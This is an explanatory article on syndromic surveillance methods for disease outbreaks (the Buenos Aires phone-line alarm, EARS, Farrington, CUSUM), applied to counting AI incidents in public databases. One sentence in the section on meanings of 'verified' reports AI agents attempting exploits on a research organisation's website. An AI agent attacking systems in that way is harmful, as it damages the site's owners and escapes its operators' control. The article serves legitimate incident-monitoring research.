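# Outbreak alarms from unconfirmed reports, and what they imply for monitoring AI incidents

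## What does it mean to act on reports that nobody has confirmed?

Syndromic surveillance means monitoring symptoms, phone calls or clinic visits, rather than confirmed diagnoses, to notice an outbreak early. Interest in it came partly from fear of a covert release of a disease agent and partly from the everyday need to track epidemics. *A methodological framework for the evaluation of syndromic surveillance systems* (Colón-González, Lake and colleagues, 2018) describes how this worked in England. The public health agency collected daily figures from the NHS 111 telephone helpline, family doctors both in and out of office hours, and emergency departments. A statistical model estimated the normal number of calls or visits each day for a complaint such as diarrhoea, and staff investigated counts that exceeded a limit based on that estimate.

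The people running such a system don't have to believe any particular caller. Someone who rings about a cough may have influenza or a cold, or may be ringing only because their spouse is worried, and whoever answers the phone cannot tell which. But if far more people ring about coughs than the usual causes would explain, something has probably changed, even though no single call proves it. Such an alarm is a reason to investigate, and only occasionally a reason to do more. In England, about 0.8% of counts above the limit led to public health action, according to figures from Colón-González and colleagues.

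People who track harm from AI systems have a similar and arguably worse problem. Accounts of a robotaxi collision, a voice-cloning fraud or a suicide after conversations with a chatbot can become public well before anyone has worked out what happened, and sometimes nobody ever does. Booth (2026) reported in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* that Simon Mylius, a researcher affiliated with MIT FutureTech, was working with the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of such cases, on a framework that uses techniques from disease surveillance.

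### From first symptom to official count

In one influenza surveillance scheme in Ontario, callers to a telephone health helpline received a swab kit by post, took their own sample and sent it back. *Evaluation of self-swabbing coupled with a telephone health helpline* reports that the median caller had been ill for 3.0 days before phoning, and that the median swab came back 8.6 days after the call. Medians do not add up exactly, but the laboratory would typically have had nothing to test until the eleventh or twelfth day of the illness.

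The result then takes more time to reach a national count. According to *Automated Biosurveillance Data from England and Wales, 1991–2011*, the outbreak detection software in England and Wales ran every weekend on the previous week's laboratory reports. It dated each case by when the laboratory's finished identification entered the database, not when the specimen was taken.

Which step takes longest varies greatly by disease and country. *Post-Pandemic Resurgence of Pertussis in Southeastern Romania, 2024*, a study of whooping cough, found a median delay of 11 days from first symptoms to specimen and 0 days from specimen to notification. Doctors rarely suspect whooping cough until the violent coughing fits begin, a week or two into the illness. In Uganda, the longer delay came after sampling. *Evaluation of the sentinel yellow fever surveillance system in Uganda, 2017–2022* found that health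 workers took samples a median of 3 days after onset, but then took a median of 37 days to send them to the laboratory. Delays were short at every step in India's COVID-19 testing network. *COVID-19 testing, timeliness and positivity from ICMR's laboratory surveillance network in India* reports a median of 2 days from symptoms to sample and 0 days for each step after that.

An agency that monitors calls or clinic visits can avoid only the delay that comes after them. By that reasoning, it would have saved weeks in Uganda and almost no time in India. In Romania, it would have saved time only if people had phoned about what still looked like an ordinary cough.

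The drawback of this saving is that an alarm raised on suspected cases may be based mostly on people who don't have yellow fever. In the Ugandan data, laboratories confirmed 15 of the 3,073 suspected cases with samples, or about one in two hundred.

### What a count of reports contains

*COVID-19 mild cases determination from correlating COVID-line calls to reported cases* (Alvarez and Marsico, 2020) divides calls to a COVID-19 phone line in Buenos Aires Province into signal and background. Signal calls come from real cases. Background calls come from people who have similar symptoms or another reason to ring, and would arrive even if the disease were absent. Telling the two apart call by call requires confirmation, a later and more reliable check, which for a disease is a laboratory test. But an agency can estimate the total background for a given place and period, called the baseline, without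 classifying individual calls. If a line that normally takes 200 calls a day takes 260, the estimated signal is 60, and the agency must still decide whether 60 is more than the normal variation in the count.

The size of the signal depends on more than the danger of the disease or the machine. It depends on exposure, the amount of activity from which harm could arise: the population in contact with a virus, or for AI the miles a fleet of cars drives and the conversations a chatbot holds. And it depends on reporting propensity, the probability that an event, once it has happened, leads to a report. Put together, and counting at most one report per event:

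expected reports = background + (exposure × rate of harm × reporting propensity)

Suppose a chatbot holds a million conversations a week, one in 10,000 of them harms somebody, and one in twenty harmed users reports it. That makes 100 harms a week and, on average, five reports on top of the background. If ten arrive the following week, we can't tell from the count alone whether the chatbot became twice as harmful, it had twice as many conversations, a news story made its users twice as ready to complain, or the extra five reports were due to chance.

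Surveillance can detect outbreaks even when few sick people report their illness. Colón-González and colleagues put the share of people with influenza who ring NHS 111 at about 1.3% (range 0.25% to 10%) and estimated that 22% of those calls are recorded under the relevant heading, "cold/flu", so fewer than three in a thousand influenza cases appear in the helpline's figures. In their simulations, the English systems, taken together, still detected national influenza outbreaks consistently. But the simulations kept the share of sick people who sought help fixed throughout each outbreak, which is a generous assumption.

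### From an AI harm to a database entry

On 9 November 2026, an autonomous bus in Toyooka, Japan, on its first day of service, swerved left to avoid a large oncoming vehicle and hit a stone wall. Nobody was hurt. The city suspended the service and published a notice that gave the time and place of the crash, listed who had been on board, and said the cause was unknown and under investigation. Five days after the crash, the notice was in the AI Incident Database as part of Incident 1825, and the investigation was still open.

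Few incidents are better documented than this one. An operator and a safety officer were on the bus, and a public body wrote down what it knew. Someone misled by a chatbot or cheated with a cloned voice has to start with a complaint, and a complaint made to the company may well stay there. McGregor, who founded the database, writes in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (2026) that many companies collect user complaints and bug reports that serve some of the purposes of incident records. They are reluctant to document harms as such, because a plaintiff's lawyers could obtain the record in court. Laws in the EU and California require developers to report some incidents to authorities, but only the most serious. When a complaint stays with the company, the public hears of the harm only if the victim, the police or a lawyer discloses it and a journalist reports it.

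An incident can enter the AI Incident Database years after it began. Prosecutors in Taiwan allege that a romance-scam ring, active since 2022, used voice-cloning technology and defrauded more than 20,000 people. They indicted 57 people on 2 September 2026, and a news agency reported it that day. The story's entry in the database is dated 14 November. The bus notice has the same entry date, although that collision had happened only five days earlier.

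A suspected infection either gets a laboratory result or drops out of the confirmed count, but an AI incident enters the database before any investigation, and one may never follow. The database's editors have tried to get something like confirmation by recording official responses from developers and deployers, a practice they took from cybersecurity. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) notes that they have very few such responses.

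### Two public databases

Anyone may submit a report to the AI Incident Database, and editors decide what to include. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) explains the database's short definition of an incident, "an alleged harm or near harm event where an AI system is implicated." The word "alleged" is important because, according to the paper, inclusion in most cases depends on whether somebody claims that the event meets the criteria.

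An incident is the event, and a report is a document about it, usually a news article. Editors attach all the reports on one event to one incident number. *From Incidents to Insights* covered 962 incidents with 4,743 reports, or about five each, but the number varies widely. Incident 968, on a pro-Kremlin disinformation network, had 27 reports when it appeared on the AI Incident Database's *Democratic integrity* page. The number of reports therefore partly reflects how much a story interested journalists. By January 2026 the collection held over 5,000 reports, according to the AI Incident Database's *Funding the AIID*, and by mid-November incident numbers had reached 1828.

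A few people do this work. The AI Incident Database's *About* page credits its lead editor, Daniel Atherton, with 902 new incidents, and the next entry, "Anonymous", with 156. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) explains that the 148 incidents added between May and July 2026 include a large group from Kosovo because Atherton noticed reports of manipulated media around an election there and then worked backwards through the local press. Atherton warns that such clusters do not measure how often harm occurred.

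The other database comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, and is almost entirely automatic. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a commercial service processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same occurrence into "events". A small language model filters the events that touch on AI, discarding any that look irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated matter. The models then repeat these steps on the individual articles, and the event receives the most common label among its articles. Another model writes the summary and checks whether the event is already in the collection. The process runs daily on events one to four days old. The OECD states that it does not independently verify the articles.

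On 5 December 2026 the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* held about 19,660 entries, up from about 18,935 some 25 days earlier, or about 29 new entries a day. The monitor includes hazards, which the OECD defines as events that could plausibly lead to harm, as well as incidents. Its entries for 5 December include a speech in which the head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, warned about AI. It also contains duplicates. A single fall in the price of Bitcoin appears twice on 4 December, under two titles. These figures therefore don't show that the monitor recorded more than ten times the harm in the AI Incident Database.

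### Three meanings of "verified"

When people say that an AI incident report is unverified they may have any of three doubts in mind.

People may doubt that a reported event happened at all. In one entry about job losses, the OECD monitor's software described the information as "unverified and anonymous" but still classed the entry as an incident.

In other cases, the event certainly happened but AI's role in it is uncertain. Atherton's list includes a fatal crash at a house in Texas, and the only evidence in the entry's title that a driver-assistance system was on is that the driver reportedly said so. Often AI was clearly used but nobody knows whose it was. Booth reports that more than a third of the incidents since 2023 involve an unknown developer. Even a capable witness may be unable to identify the AI involved. When AI agents attempted exploits on the website of Epoch AI, a research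 organisation, in October 2026, Epoch knew what had happened and which testing firm had run the agents, but its report named no model because it had not independently verified which ones were involved.

The last doubt is whether the system contributed to the harm. In May 2023, a patient had a stroke during sinus surgery while the surgical team was allegedly using an AI-enabled navigation system. The question is whether the stroke would have happened without it. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) point out in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* that such counterfactual questions may be impossible to answer, even when the law requires reporting and the developer cooperates.

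A single laboratory test can more or less settle whether to count a suspected infection as a case, because it shows whether the virus is present. No comparable test exists for an AI harm. An investigator could confirm that a person died and had been using a chatbot without learning whether the chatbot contributed to the death.

Unlike case-by-case investigation, though, the disease method may provide evidence of harm here without a verdict on any single death. So many people use chatbots that some would die by suicide in any given month even if chatbots had no effect, and newspapers would report some of those deaths as chatbot stories. Such reports are background in the strict sense, although every fact in them may be true. If someone could estimate how many to expect, an excess over that number would be evidence that chatbots contribute to harm.

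But that depends on whether someone can make the estimate. Health agencies can check their estimates because laboratory results follow, usually after a fairly short, measurable delay. They can treat a rise in calls as a rise in illness as long as roughly the same kinds of people keep calling for roughly the same reasons. Which parts of the method still work for AI incidents, where confirmation may take years or never come, and where one editor's curiosity about Kosovo can change the count?

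## How did the Buenos Aires phone-line alarm work?

In the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic, patients in Buenos Aires Province, Argentina, could wait up to a week between reporting their first symptoms and getting a laboratory result. The health ministry of the province, which has more than 17 million inhabitants, wanted to know where infections were rising before the results came in. Alvarez, Obando and colleagues did this by counting calls to a phone line, as described in *Estimating COVID-19 cases and outbreaks on-stream through phone calls* (2021). Their method is one equation with two coefficients, plus a calculation of how uncertain the answer is. A newspaper profile in El Cronista, *Este investigador argentino puede predecir los brotes del virus en el pais*, presents the method as a form of artificial intelligence, though Ezequiel Alvarez fairly describes it there as "una forma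 de hacer una cuenta" (a way of doing a sum).

### Which calls counted

The province opened the line in February 2020, and people could dial 148 with any question about COVID-19. Callers who chose the menu option for symptoms spoke to a trained operator, who asked a short set of questions and registered the call only if the caller seemed to be a suspected case or a close contact of one. Alvarez and colleagues used only registered calls, so their data left out people asking about quarantine rules but might well have included some who just had a bad cold.

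Registering a call also started its confirmation. The operator's record went to the epidemiological surveillance team, which ordered a swab, and the laboratory result was added to the same record some days later.

Operators also wrote down addresses, but so many were misspelled or ambiguous that only about 50–70% could be reconstructed. The district was reliable, so the researchers worked with districts, which average about 500,000 inhabitants in the area they studied.

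### From calls to cases

Alvarez and colleagues assume that background calls are proportional to a district's population and to the number of days, and that signal calls are proportional to its number of infected people. In practice they have to use confirmed cases, dated by the day on which somebody opened the record. For any district and period:

registered calls = (θp × days × population) + (θI × confirmed cases)

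Here θp is the number of background calls per inhabitant per day, and θI is the number of calls per confirmed case. This second number is not quite the probability that an infected person calls, because operators also registered close contacts, many of them uninfected. The number of contacts grows with the number of cases, so their calls are counted in θI rather than in the background. The confirmed cases also leave out infected people who were never tested.

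To find the two coefficients, the researchers took the calls and cases from 1 May to 26 June 2020 and split the period into two equal halves. Each district in each half gave one data point if it had more than 100 calls, which left 43 points. A least-squares fit then finds the pair of coefficients for which the squared differences between the calculated and the actual numbers of calls add up to the smallest total. The results were:

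- θp = 5.16 ± 1.59 background calls per million inhabitants per day
- θI = 0.69 ± 0.05 calls per confirmed case

A district of 500,000 people would thus produce two or three background calls a day. The background rate is much less certain than θI, with an uncertainty of 31% compared with 7%. The equation accounted for 91% of the variation in calls among the 43 points (R² = 0.91).

Alvarez and colleagues used the same two numbers for districts with very different social conditions, and accepted that this might bias the estimates slightly. They also warned that the values depend strongly on how operators filter the calls, and advised refitting them after any major change in testing. The definition of a suspected case did vary over time, according to *Abordaje comunitario de la pandemia de COVID en Quilmes* (Bustos, Buey and colleagues, 2020), an account by local and provincial health staff.

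Once the coefficients are known, anyone can turn the equation round:

estimated cases = (registered calls − θp × days × population) ÷ θI

Everything on the right-hand side is available at the end of the same day. The result is a total for the whole district.

### An example with 20 calls

Take an invented district of 600,000 people where operators register 20 calls in two days. The expected background is 5.16 per million × 2 days × 600,000 people, or about 6.2 calls. That leaves 13.8 calls, and dividing by 0.69 gives 20 estimated cases. (It is a coincidence that this equals the number of calls.)

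How far off could the 20 be? Alvarez and colleagues use the standard formula for error propagation: work out how much each uncertain input could shift the estimate, square these amounts, add them and take the square root. They treat the calls as a Poisson count, which means a count of independent random events, and the uncertainty of such a count is its square root. For the invented district this gives:

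| Source of uncertainty | Effect on the estimated cases |
|---|---|
| Chance variation in the 20 calls (± 4.5 calls) | ± 6.5 |
| Background rate θp (± 1.9 calls) | ± 2.8 |
| Calls per case θI | ± 1.5 |
| All three combined | ± 7.2 |

The estimate is 20 ± 7.2 cases. Its significance, the estimate divided by its uncertainty, is about 2.8. Other ways of computing significance can give quite different values for the same calls. Most of the uncertainty comes from the small number of calls, so even if the ministry knew both coefficients perfectly, the significance would rise only to 3.1.

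Alvarez and colleagues ignored the correlation between errors in θp and θI, which arises because a fit that assigns too many calls to the background leaves too few for the cases. Ignoring it does little harm. In the example, including the correlation could raise the significance to about 3.0 at most.

The last step, dividing by θI, hardly affects the alarm. Counted in calls instead of cases, the excess is 13.8 ± 4.9, and its significance is still about 2.8. An agency that knew the background but not how many calls one case produces could therefore raise the same alarm, though it couldn't estimate how many cases were behind the calls. That is encouraging for monitoring AI incidents, where confirmed cases are scarce. But Alvarez and colleagues got their background rate from a fit that needed confirmed cases to separate the two kinds of call, so without confirmed cases the background would have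 to be estimated another way.

### Ranking the districts

Before June, many districts had only about 5–10 estimated cases a day, so the researchers added each district's estimates for the last two days to reduce the effect of chance. They then ranked the districts by the significance of this total.

Significance here measures how far the estimate is from zero cases. A value of 2.8 is fairly good evidence that a district has some COVID-19, but it doesn't show that the district has more than last week. If the invented district had a steady 100 cases a day for a month, its two-day total would be 200 ± 23, with a significance of almost 9, even though cases weren't rising.

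The ranking partly accounts for a district's population. If a district of 1.7 million people had the same 20 estimated cases, the significance would drop from 2.8 to about 1.8, because the larger background adds uncertainty. Alvarez and colleagues also calculated cases per 100,000 inhabitants, to be equally sensitive to all districts. This barely changes a ranking by significance, since dividing by a known population shrinks the estimate and its uncertainty by the same factor.

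To find districts where cases were rising, the alarm fitted a straight line to each district's estimates for the last three days and ranked the districts by the significance of the slope. Three days is the shortest period that can contain two daily increases in a row, and it is short enough for the alarm to come well before laboratory results.

Three days is also a very short period for such small numbers. If the three points have equal weight, the slope is half the difference between the last day and the first. Suppose the invented district registered 5, 8 and then 12 calls, with the last two days making up the 20 calls in the earlier example. The estimates are 2.8, 7.1 and 12.9 cases, so the slope is about 5 extra cases a day. But chance variation in the calls alone makes that uncertain by 3, so the significance is only about 1.7, even though daily calls more than doubled. The two rankings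 also share data, so one unusually busy day at the end can push a district up both. A high place in both is therefore weaker evidence than it looks.

To check the ranking, ministry staff usually rang registered callers back to find out where in the district they lived. They then sent a team from DETECTAR, the national programme for finding and testing suspected cases, to see whether the situation there matched the estimate.

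### Villa Azul, May 2020

Alvarez and colleagues describe in detail the case of Villa Azul, a poor neighbourhood of about 3,100 people on the border between the districts of Quilmes and Avellaneda. *El impacto de la urbanización de un barrio popular en la salud* (Garigiola, 2022), a thesis on the outbreak, reports that Avellaneda had rebuilt about 90% of its side, with paved streets and running water, while on the Quilmes side large families lived in very small houses along alleys too narrow for an ambulance.

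On Wednesday 20 May, Quilmes ranked first in the province both for cases per inhabitant over two days and for the three-day slope. It had almost as many estimated cases as La Matanza, a district with about three times as many people. The surveillance team checked where the calls came from and found an excess from Villa Azul.

On Thursday 21 May, a DETECTAR team began swabbing people there door to door, and laboratory staff processed the swabs urgently. A nurse who lived in the neighbourhood told Ramacciotti, Guerrero and Gilligan (2022), in *Aprender al calor de una crisis sanitaria*, that eight out of ten swabs came back positive. The teams returned on Friday and Saturday.

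Bustos and colleagues report that by Sunday 24 May, 126 suspected cases had been identified and the laboratory had confirmed 92 of them. That was 15% of all cases in Quilmes up to then, in a neighbourhood with about half a percent of Quilmes's population. The authorities closed Villa Azul the same day. The Buenos Aires Times reported that there were fences at every corner and that the immediate aim was to keep the virus from crossing a highway into Villa Itatí, where another 16,000 people lived in overcrowded conditions. The strict lockdown ended on 8 June.

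The order of these steps seems sensible. An unconfirmed excess of calls led to more phone calls and then a visit, and the authorities restricted people's movements only after laboratory results came in.

The ministry also lost a lot of information by working with whole districts. At the fitted background rate, Villa Azul's 3,100 people would produce about one call every two months. Three calls in two days would have stood out clearly if the system could have assigned calls to neighbourhoods automatically. Instead, the excess had to stand out among calls from more than half a million people.

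### Did the alarm find the outbreak?

Alvarez and colleagues call the tool crucial to controlling the outbreak in time. Other accounts of that week make its role less clear.

The first known case in Villa Azul was also dated 20 May. Bustos and colleagues give this date, as does *Vigilancia y Seroprevalencia* (Muñoz, Pífano and colleagues, 2020), a study of antibodies in the neighbourhood. If this is the date of a laboratory result, the alarm came no earlier than the first confirmed case, though it still came four days before the authorities confirmed an outbreak.

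A Quilmes health official gave Garigiola a different explanation of how the municipality found out. The official had been following the confirmed cases in Quilmes every day and had noticed nothing unusual in Villa Azul until Avellaneda's health secretary mentioned ten cases from the Quilmes side of the neighbourhood. Those cases were missing from the Quilmes figures because the patients had addresses in Avellaneda, which many residents used to get services there. Ramacciotti and colleagues also write that the authorities ordered the door-to-door search after more than seven people had tested positive. Bustos and colleagues list what Quilmes did about the epidemic but don't mention the phone alarm.

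These accounts could both be true. The alarm belonged to the province and the official worked for the municipality, so the province and municipality may have learned of the outbreak separately, within a day or so of each other. But the search could quite possibly have started at about the same time without the alarm. Quilmes had already held DETECTAR operations in two other neighbourhoods, on 5 and 15 May. According to the official, residents also blocked a highway the day after the first testing operation on the Avellaneda side, to demand tests on the Quilmes side.

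The paper on the alarm is an account by people who took part in the events, though that doesn't make it wrong. Nicolás Kreplak, who co-wrote it, was the province's deputy health minister, and Notife's *Villa Azul empezó hoy la etapa de aislamiento focalizado* lists him at the meeting that decided to ease the lockdown.

The false addresses could also have affected the alarm. Operators registered callers by district, so if some residents of the Quilmes side gave their Avellaneda address on the phone, their calls would have raised the estimate for Avellaneda and understated the excess in Quilmes.

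The outbreak was no longer small when it was found, whoever found it. A local doctor told Ramacciotti and colleagues that the feeling among staff was "llegamos tarde" (we arrived late). The official told Garigiola that more than 70% of tests were positive, which suggested many more cases the teams had not reached. An alarm based on symptoms can come days before laboratory results and still be a week or two behind the arrival of the virus.

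The results of the lockdown seem fairly good. Muñoz and colleagues tested 284 adults in mid-July and found antibodies in 14.8%, compared with the 53.4% that Bustos and colleagues cite for Villa 31, a similar neighbourhood in the capital. The 14.8% is probably too low, because only 7 of the 27 people in the sample with an earlier confirmed infection had antibodies. The virus also spread in Villa Itatí, where confirmed cases rose from 6 on the day before the lockdown began to 1,067 by 22 August. These figures are evidence about the lockdown and the door-to-door testing, and we can't tell from them how much the phone alarm contributed.

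### What the good fit does and doesn't prove

The researchers built the system in a hurry and had no time to validate it before the province began to use it. They took its high R² as a sign that it was working, but R² is a weak test of an alarm. Larger districts have more calls and more cases, so an equation can fit well just by reflecting differences in size. La Matanza, with 1.7 million inhabitants, is about three times as large as any other district in the data, and a single outlier like that can raise R² a lot.

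The equation has a separate term for population, so if calls depended on population alone, the fitted θI would be near zero. It is about 14 standard errors from zero. Districts with many confirmed cases for their size did get more calls. But each data point covers four weeks, while the alarm has to detect a change within two or three days. The four-week totals would still agree well even if calls lagged several days behind infections.

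I̶t̶

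## How is a baseline set, and what does a significance threshold guarantee?

Alvarez and colleagues could tell background from signal because they eventually received laboratory results. Most surveillance systems instead set the baseline from earlier counts of the same kind of unconfirmed report, and raise an alarm when today's count exceeds a threshold above that baseline.

The methods differ mainly in which earlier days they use to set the baseline. That choice determines how much history an agency needs before it can start and which outbreaks it is likely to miss.

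### The last few days as a baseline

The Early Aberration Reporting System (EARS) of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention compares today with the past week. Its simplest version is:

C1 = (today's count − mean of the previous 7 days) ÷ standard deviation of those 7 days

The standard deviation measures how widely the daily counts scatter around their mean. A C1 above 3 raises an alarm. C2 has the same formula but skips the two days before today and takes its baseline from the seven days before those, so the first cases of an outbreak don't immediately raise the baseline. C3 adds up the C2 values of the last three days, leaving out earlier days that had already raised an alarm.

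C1 can start after one week, so it is useful where nobody has older data. *Effectiveness of the Facility for Elderly Surveillance System (FESSy)* describes Japanese care homes where software applied the C1 rule to residents' symptoms in 2023 and 2024. The software emailed the managers, local doctors and the public health centre whenever a unit's count exceeded the rule's threshold.

Seven days are too few to measure the scatter well. If the counts followed a normal distribution and the agency knew their true mean and standard deviation, only 0.13% of quiet days would be more than three standard deviations above the mean. *Prospective Detection of Outbreaks* (Allévius and Höhle, 2018) calculates that the figure is 1.55% when both are estimated from seven days. Small counts raise the false-alarm rate further. In one of the paper's examples, the seven counts are all 1 or 2, and chance alone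 would raise an alarm 9.5% of the time. With a 28-day baseline, the false-alarm rate of a three-standard-deviation rule would fall to about 0.3%. ESSENCE, another American system, uses 28 days with a two-day gap, according to *Developments in the Roles, Features, and Evaluation of Alerting Algorithms* (Burkom, Elbert and colleagues, 2008).

Short windows are also bad at detecting slow outbreaks, because the outbreak soon becomes part of its own baseline. Suppose the count rises by the same number every day, with no random variation. Once the rise has lasted a week, C1 is 1.85, however steep it is. C2 settles at 2.8, which is still below 3. Even cases that double every three days give a C1 of only 2.6. C3 can detect such rises, since three C2 values of 2.8 add up to more than 8, but it takes longer.

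### Past years as a baseline

An agency with several years of data can ask what is normal for the time of year. *Impact of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza on Emergency Department Visits* traces this approach to Serfling, who in 1963 fitted a yearly wave to weekly deaths outside influenza periods, extended it into the influenza season and attributed the excess deaths to influenza. In its simplest form:

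expected count in week t = a + b × t + c × sin(2πt/52) + d × cos(2πt/52)

The first two terms are a straight-line trend, and the other two make a wave with one peak a year. A slow outbreak can't raise this baseline much, because the baseline is calculated from data for other periods. Serfling's method therefore suits large seasonal epidemics of a familiar disease.

But someone has to decide which past weeks were epidemic and leave them out of the baseline. *Outbreak detection algorithms based on generalized linear model* (Zareie, Poorolajal and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of removing the highest 15% of values, a fairly arbitrary cutoff. The disease must also have a clear season. In India, influenza circulates through much of the year, and *Evaluation of data sources and approaches for estimation of influenza‐associated mortality* concludes that Serfling's method might not be appropriate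 there.

Even clear seasonal patterns may not follow a smooth wave. *Automated real time constant-specificity surveillance for disease outbreaks* (Wieland, Brownstein and colleagues, 2007) tested several methods on 12 years of visits for breathing problems to a children's emergency department. Visits rose every spring in the allergy season. The method that modelled the seasons as a smooth wave didn't capture that rise, so it gave extra false alarms in May.

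Farrington's method, which the English health agency has used since the early 1990s, is more flexible. It models counts directly and has a way of dealing with past outbreaks. Simms, Charlett and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting the Flexible Farrington Algorithm for daily situational awareness and alert system*, describe the current version, which fits this equation to five years of weekly counts:

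log(expected count) = θ + β × t + δ

Here θ is the starting level, β is the trend, and δ takes one of ten values depending on the time of year. After a first fit, the algorithm looks for past weeks with counts far above the fitted curve and gives them less weight in the next one. A week more than 2.58 standard deviations out gets a weight of one over the square of that distance, so a week 5 standard deviations out has only 1/25 of its usual influence. The threshold is the count that background would exceed with a probability of 0.5%. The agency then calculates a score:

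exceedance score = (count − expected count) ÷ (threshold − expected count)

A score of 1 or more raises an alarm. If the Buenos Aires estimate of 6.2 ± 1.9 background calls had come from a history of this kind, the threshold would be about 16 calls, and 20 calls would score 1.4.

Reducing the weight of high counts can go too far, since some of them are chance variation and belong in the baseline. Enki, Garthwaite and colleagues (2016), in *Comparison of Statistical Algorithms for the Detection of Infectious Disease Outbreaks*, compared the original Farrington method with two newer versions on weekly counts of 959 infectious organisms. They split each series into background and outbreaks, moved the outbreaks forward by a year and recombined the two, so that they knew where the outbreaks were. The original method raised false alarms in 1.63% of quiet weeks and detected 57% of outbreaks. The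 newer versions raised false alarms in 0.76% and 0.87% of quiet weeks and detected 51% and 53% of outbreaks. All three detected more than 80% of outbreaks that lasted at least seven weeks, but about half of one-week outbreaks.

Neither a new disease nor a chatbot released last spring has five years of history from which to set a baseline. When COVID-19 arrived, Simms and colleagues cut the baseline to 42 days, ending two weeks before the current day, and adjusted for the day of the week instead of the season. This made the method usable within two months, but it could no longer account for what is normal at a given time of year.

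Seasonal-trend decomposition is a compromise that can work with about 90 days of data. It splits the square root of each daily count into four parts:

√count = long-term trend + season + day of the week + noise

The square root helps because the standard deviation of a Poisson count grows with its mean, while the standard deviation of its square root is about 0.5 almost regardless of the mean. The expected count is the square of the sum of the first three parts, plus the variance of the noise. The method raises an alarm when a Poisson count with that mean would rarely be as high as the observed count. The seasonal part adapts to the data over roughly three months instead of repeating the same curve every year, so an early influenza season distorts the baseline less. However, an outbreak that builds up over several months may look like a seasonal change, and the method is unsuitable for counts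 close to zero.

What belongs in the baseline also depends on what the agency wants to detect. Wieland and colleagues left ordinary winter influenza in theirs. That is sensible for detecting anthrax or an unusually severe influenza strain, but a system using that baseline can't reliably detect an average influenza season.

### Small rises that last

All these methods can miss an excess that is never large on any one day. A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, adds the daily excesses together. If z is today's count minus the expected count, divided by the standard deviation, then:

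today's sum = yesterday's sum + z − k, or 0 if that is negative

The constant k is an allowance that stops ordinary variation from building up, and the alarm goes off when the sum exceeds a limit h. With k = 0.5 and h = 4, an excess of 1.5 standard deviations a day raises the sum by 1 each day and sets off the CUSUM alarm on the fifth day, though it would never reach a threshold of 3 standard deviations. A single spike of 4 standard deviations adds only 3.5 to the sum, so it doesn't set off the alarm.

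The CUSUM adds up errors in the baseline in the same way. If the expected count is one standard deviation too low, the sum grows by about 0.5 a day and the alarm goes off around the ninth day, even with no outbreak. An agency should be fairly sure of its baseline before it uses a CUSUM.

*Monitoring emerging pathogens using negative nucleic acid test results from endemic pathogens* looked for signs of a new pig virus in negative tests for an older one. A CUSUM detected the 2013 outbreak earlier than Farrington's method did, but it gave five false alarms and Farrington's gave none. Some of those alarms came in the weeks before the outbreak, so a few might have been early detections.

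| Method | Data needed | Detects best | Tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| EARS C1 and C2 | 7 to 9 days | Sudden jumps | Gradual rises |
| EARS C3 | About 11 days | Rises over several days | The first day of a jump |
| Serfling | Several years with a clear season | Large seasonal epidemics | Small outbreaks, especially where seasons vary |
| Farrington | Usually 5 years | Outbreaks lasting several weeks | Many one-week outbreaks |
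| Seasonal-trend decomposition | About 90 days | Outbreaks of days to weeks | Rises over several months |
| CUSUM | Enough for a reliable expected count | Small, lasting rises | Single spikes |

No method does well on every measure. Bédubourg and Le Strat (2017), in *Evaluation and comparison of statistical methods for early temporal detection of outbreaks*, ran 21 methods on simulated weekly counts. The improved Farrington method raised false alarms in 1.0% of quiet weeks and detected 43% of outbreaks. Four versions of the CUSUM detected 77–84% but raised false alarms in about 40% or more of quiet weeks. The C3 method detected 54% of outbreaks at some point, but only 8.5% in their first week. Bédubourg and Le Strat acknowledge that default software settings account for part of these differences. A more cautious CUSUM would raise fewer false alarms.

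### When counts vary more than chance allows

A Poisson count has a variance equal to its mean. This equality holds when people fall ill and seek help independently of each other, but often they don't. One child may infect two siblings who then go to the same hospital, and a television report may prompt hundreds of people to call on the same evening. Counts then vary more than they would if the events were independent, which is called overdispersion.

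Suppose a hospital expects 20 visits a day. If visits are independent, the standard deviation is √20, or 4.5, and a threshold three standard deviations above the mean is 33.4. But if the variance is three times the mean, the standard deviation is 7.7, and the same threshold is only 1.7 standard deviations above the mean. Days without an outbreak would then exceed it about 4% of the time instead of 0.13%, or thirty times as often.

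Farrington's method deals with this by multiplying the variance by a constant φ estimated from the data. One constant may not be enough, because in the data that Wieland and colleagues used, the variance ranged from about one to more than three times the mean, depending on the time of year.

Many other methods assume that the variance never changes, so their threshold stays the same distance above the expected count all year. That distance is too small in winter, when visits vary a lot, and too large in summer. Wieland and colleagues set five standard methods to give about one false alarm a week on average, but four of them gave more false alarms in winter and fewer in summer. Those four also seemed better at detecting simulated outbreaks in winter, even though winter counts are noisier, but only because their winter thresholds were too low.

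Wieland and colleagues therefore built two models. The first estimates the expected number of visits from the long-term trend, the day of the year and the day of the week. The second takes the squared errors of the first and estimates, from the same three things, how large they should be today, which gives a variance for each day. The threshold is:

threshold = expected count + λ × expected standard deviation for that day

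They chose the value of λ that would have given the false-alarm rate they wanted over six years of past data. They found no evidence that the method's false-alarm rate varied by weekday, month or year. At a false-alarm rate of about 3%, the method detected 58% of simulated outbreaks that added five patients a day for a week, compared with 36–42% for four of the older methods. A Poisson regression detected 68%, but with a false-alarm rate of 5%.

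A steady false-alarm rate matters because staff need to know how seriously to take an alarm. If false alarms are three times as common in January as in July, a January alarm is weaker evidence of an outbreak, but staff can't tell this from the alarm alone.

However, six years is a lot of data, and the method isn't much use for rare complaints. An agency with only a few months of counts can still estimate a single φ, which is probably much better than assuming Poisson variation.

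### Two meanings of significance

Once an agency has a baseline, it can measure an excess in two ways, both called significance. In the Buenos Aires example, a district registered 20 calls when 6.2 ± 1.9 were expected, an excess of 13.8.

Alvarez and colleagues asked how far the excess is from zero, given its own uncertainty:

13.8 ÷ √(20 + 1.9²) = 2.8

An alarm usually depends on a different question: how rare would 20 calls be if there were no outbreak? In that case the true average is about 6.2, so the chance variation should be that of a count around 6.2:

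13.8 ÷ √(6.2 + 1.9²) = 4.4

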